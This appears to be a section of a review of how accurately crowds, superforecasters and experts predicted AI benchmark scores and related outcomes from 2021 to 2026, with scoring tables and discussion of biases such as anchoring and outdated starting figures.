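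On yes-or-no questions about AI, accuracy fell more as the time to resolution grew. In the comments on his March analysis, Grilo reported that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But only 13 questions had been open long enough for the one-year figure, and the Metaculus prediction scored much better on them, at 0.107.

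Larger crowds were no more accurate. The tournament's questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, and Prieto found no correlation between that number and the log score. He thought the crowds were probably already large enough that adding people would help little. Grilo's data on 33 yes-or-no AI questions also show practically no correlation between accuracy and the number of forecasters.

The tournament is a poor test of whether bigger crowds forecast better. All but one of the questions about June 2021 had more than 50 forecasters, and none of the later questions did. Any benefit from a bigger crowd is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the shorter horizon and the ranges the question writers chose.

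### The earlier series did better

The forecasters in Metaculus's AI series of late 2019 and early 2020 were a mix of the site's top performers and AI safety experts, who answered on a separate part of the site. On the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, Prieto calculated a mean log score of 1.766, equivalent to giving the correct answer about 3.4 times the probability density that a uniform forecast would. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, the mean was 0.246 bits better than a 50% guess, equivalent to putting 59% on the correct answer every time. Prieto found very weak evidence that the yes-or-no forecasts were too cautious.

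The small group of experts scored higher than the larger crowd competing for money, but on only 11 questions, which is very few when scores vary so widely between questions. If the scores varied as much as they did in the tournament, the 95% interval around the experts' 1.766 would extend about 1.3 bits either way and so would include the tournament's 0.701. The two sets of questions also had different subjects and ranges, so even a reliable gap between the scores would not show which group was better at forecasting.

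## Have later crowds forecast AI benchmarks better?

Most later crowds also underestimated progress on benchmarks, some by much more than the tournament's entrants had. The main exception is a survey about 2025, whose median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and erred in both directions on the other three.

### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

In August 2021, four months after forecasting closed in the Metaculus tournament, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group commissioned new forecasts through Hypermind, again with funding from Open Philanthropy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions at levels from high school to professional. Something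 Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

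*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions.

The forecasters expected the record on MATH to be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. That day, Google published Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. A day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters had given almost no probability to such a jump, and their forecasts for later years were also far too low. They expected 21% by June 2023, when the record was 69.6%, and 52% by June 2025, by which time models were scoring about 97% on a 500-problem subset.

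Low effort may explain some of this. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. But forecasters with better pay and better tools also underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. The group used software without the limit, yet the score of 50.3%, reached four years early, was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast. Steinhardt himself had thought in 2021 that the Hypermind crowd expected surprisingly fast progress.

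### What another year of information was worth

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU for June 2023, and a year later he compared them with those of other groups. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Metaculus's crowd forecast from the same day was similar but slightly higher, and he judged it marginally better than his own. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH, with a fairly narrow range that included the result. On MMLU its median in July was only 72.5%, and the result was far outside its mid-August distribution.

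Forecasts of MATH probably improved mostly because forecasters had more information. In 2021, Hypermind's crowd forecast a June 2023 score that was almost 49 points too low. When it forecast the same date again after Minerva, the result fell within its range. Forecasting had also become easier, because the record rose 43 points between the first set of forecasts and June 2022 but only 19 points over the following year.

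Metaculus beat Hypermind on MMLU even though Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer to gather information. They could also have read the post in which Steinhardt called their median too low and pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. Hypermind's combined forecast may have included old forecasts that nobody had updated. One participant thought Hypermind's traders knew less about AI and that displaying the current record pulled uninformed forecasters downwards, much like the anchoring in the Metaculus tournament.

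Metaculus's lead rests on only two questions, and the MATH result depended on a rule about training data. The OpenAI paper that set the record also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but the method used data that the question did not allow. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's slight overestimate would probably have become an underestimate.

He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. In 2022 he had listed ways in which systems might improve on MATH, and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. Afterwards he attributed about 11 points to GPT-4's size and training, and 8 to teaching it to write out solutions step by step. He had foreseen versions of both, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too.

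*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also reports that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. The evidence is thin, because Steinhardt had formal forecasts from other experts only in the second year. His impression of them in the first year came from casual conversations.

### Superforecasters and experts

Those formal forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and then revised their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

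For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome. For the benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

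| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Better language models helped with all four outcomes, so the outcomes are not independent, but the average probability of 9.7% that superforecasters gave them is still hard to explain as bad luck.

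Some of the superforecasters had started from an outdated record. Their first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the score Minerva had already reached. They raised their forecasts in the later stage, though evidently not enough, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating AI.

The experts' advantage on AI may reflect optimism about technology more than better judgement. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, the experts nearly twice as much as the superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally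 accurate.

Steinhardt had also ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters in 2023, with Metaculus above both. None of the benchmark questions had resolved yet, because they were about 2024 and 2030, so he compared the forecasts with Metaculus's newer forecast for 2024. This meant he was judging Metaculus's earlier forecast against its own later one.

The Institute compared its forecasts with a trend line, which Prieto and Metaculus had not done. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend line. These results cover every subject in the tournament, including many unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly, both of which favour simple rules. The results may not hold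 for AI benchmarks, which changed quickly.

### The survey that came closest

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Five of the questions were about benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Record given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
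| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts mostly good, with Cybench as the only clear exception. It first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, so the forecast error on OSWorld was larger than its write-up suggests.

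The almost perfect forecast on FrontierMath combines two large errors in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model's reported score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered by then, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Those early forecasts turned out to be about 30 points too low, while forecasts made after the announcement were about 10 points too high. If AI Digest had closed the survey a few weeks earlier, its FrontierMath forecast would have been its least accurate.

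Faulty starting figures affected other questions. AI Digest told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45%. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting figure may have been too high. The 71.7% figure for o3 allowed the model five attempts at each task, while the question counted only single attempts.

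The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result, although only 127 to 149 people per question gave a valid interval. In Steinhardt's first round, by contrast, two of the four results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals.

AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were not a representative sample of AI researchers, nor were they chosen for past accuracy. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad consequences.

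A crowd this enthusiastic was likely to look accurate in a year of rapid progress, whether or not it could have predicted a slow one. But enthusiasm does not fully explain its accuracy. The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on the benchmarks than the rest and scored slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even this crowd underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, as the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But applying the median forecast's growth rate to the correct figure would still have given only about $22 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology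 as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI passed many forecasts for 2026 well before the end of the year. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting panel, and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.

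Todd had expected higher scores than most of the panel on both benchmarks. The FrontierMath forecasts show how much recruitment matters. AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panellists, answering at least seven months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the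 end of 2027.

He blames his own low forecasts partly on doubt about whether a speed-up in 2024 would last. He also says he misjudged how scores rise from a low base, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The same mistake could explain the forecasts for MATH in 2021, when the record was 6.9%.

Scoring forecasts before they come due makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A new record can prove a forecast too low months early, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline. Todd acknowledges that his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. The same caution applies to Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey. She reported on Planned Obsolescence that one of her January forecasts for 2026, on the length of software tasks AI can complete,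 already looked too conservative by early March. AI Digest's survey for 2026 has no results yet.

Some forecasters expected faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A July update raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario reflects the unusually aggressive views of a few people, so it is weak evidence about crowd forecasts.

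### Why the exercises are hard to compare

The choice of benchmark probably matters most. The Metaculus tournament included several stalled leaderboards, while the later exercises mostly used tests that companies were competing on. Scores on some of these tests, such as MATH and FrontierMath, started very low, which left plenty of room for a sudden jump. So the later crowds could have missed by more without being worse forecasters.

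Forecast horizons also varied, from about 10 months for Steinhardt's first forecasts to about a year for the AI Digest survey and around two years for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 2024 benchmark questions. Other questions stayed open almost until the result was known. On Metaculus, romeodean (2024) asked *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* GPQA is a test of graduate-level science. The community's last forecast was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%, but people could update their forecasts until the final day of 2024, so the match is no evidence of foresight.

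In August 2023, in response to Prieto's analysis, Metaculus set up something close to a like-for-like test by asking its forecasters how much the site's community would continue to underestimate benchmark progress. An answer above 0.5 would mean continued underestimation; the equivalent figure for the tournament was 0.63. It is unclear whether the question has resolved. Mühlbacher, who announced it, also urged people to revise their benchmark forecasts if the crowd's answer moved far from 0.5. Such revisions would have helped remove the bias that Metaculus was trying to measure.
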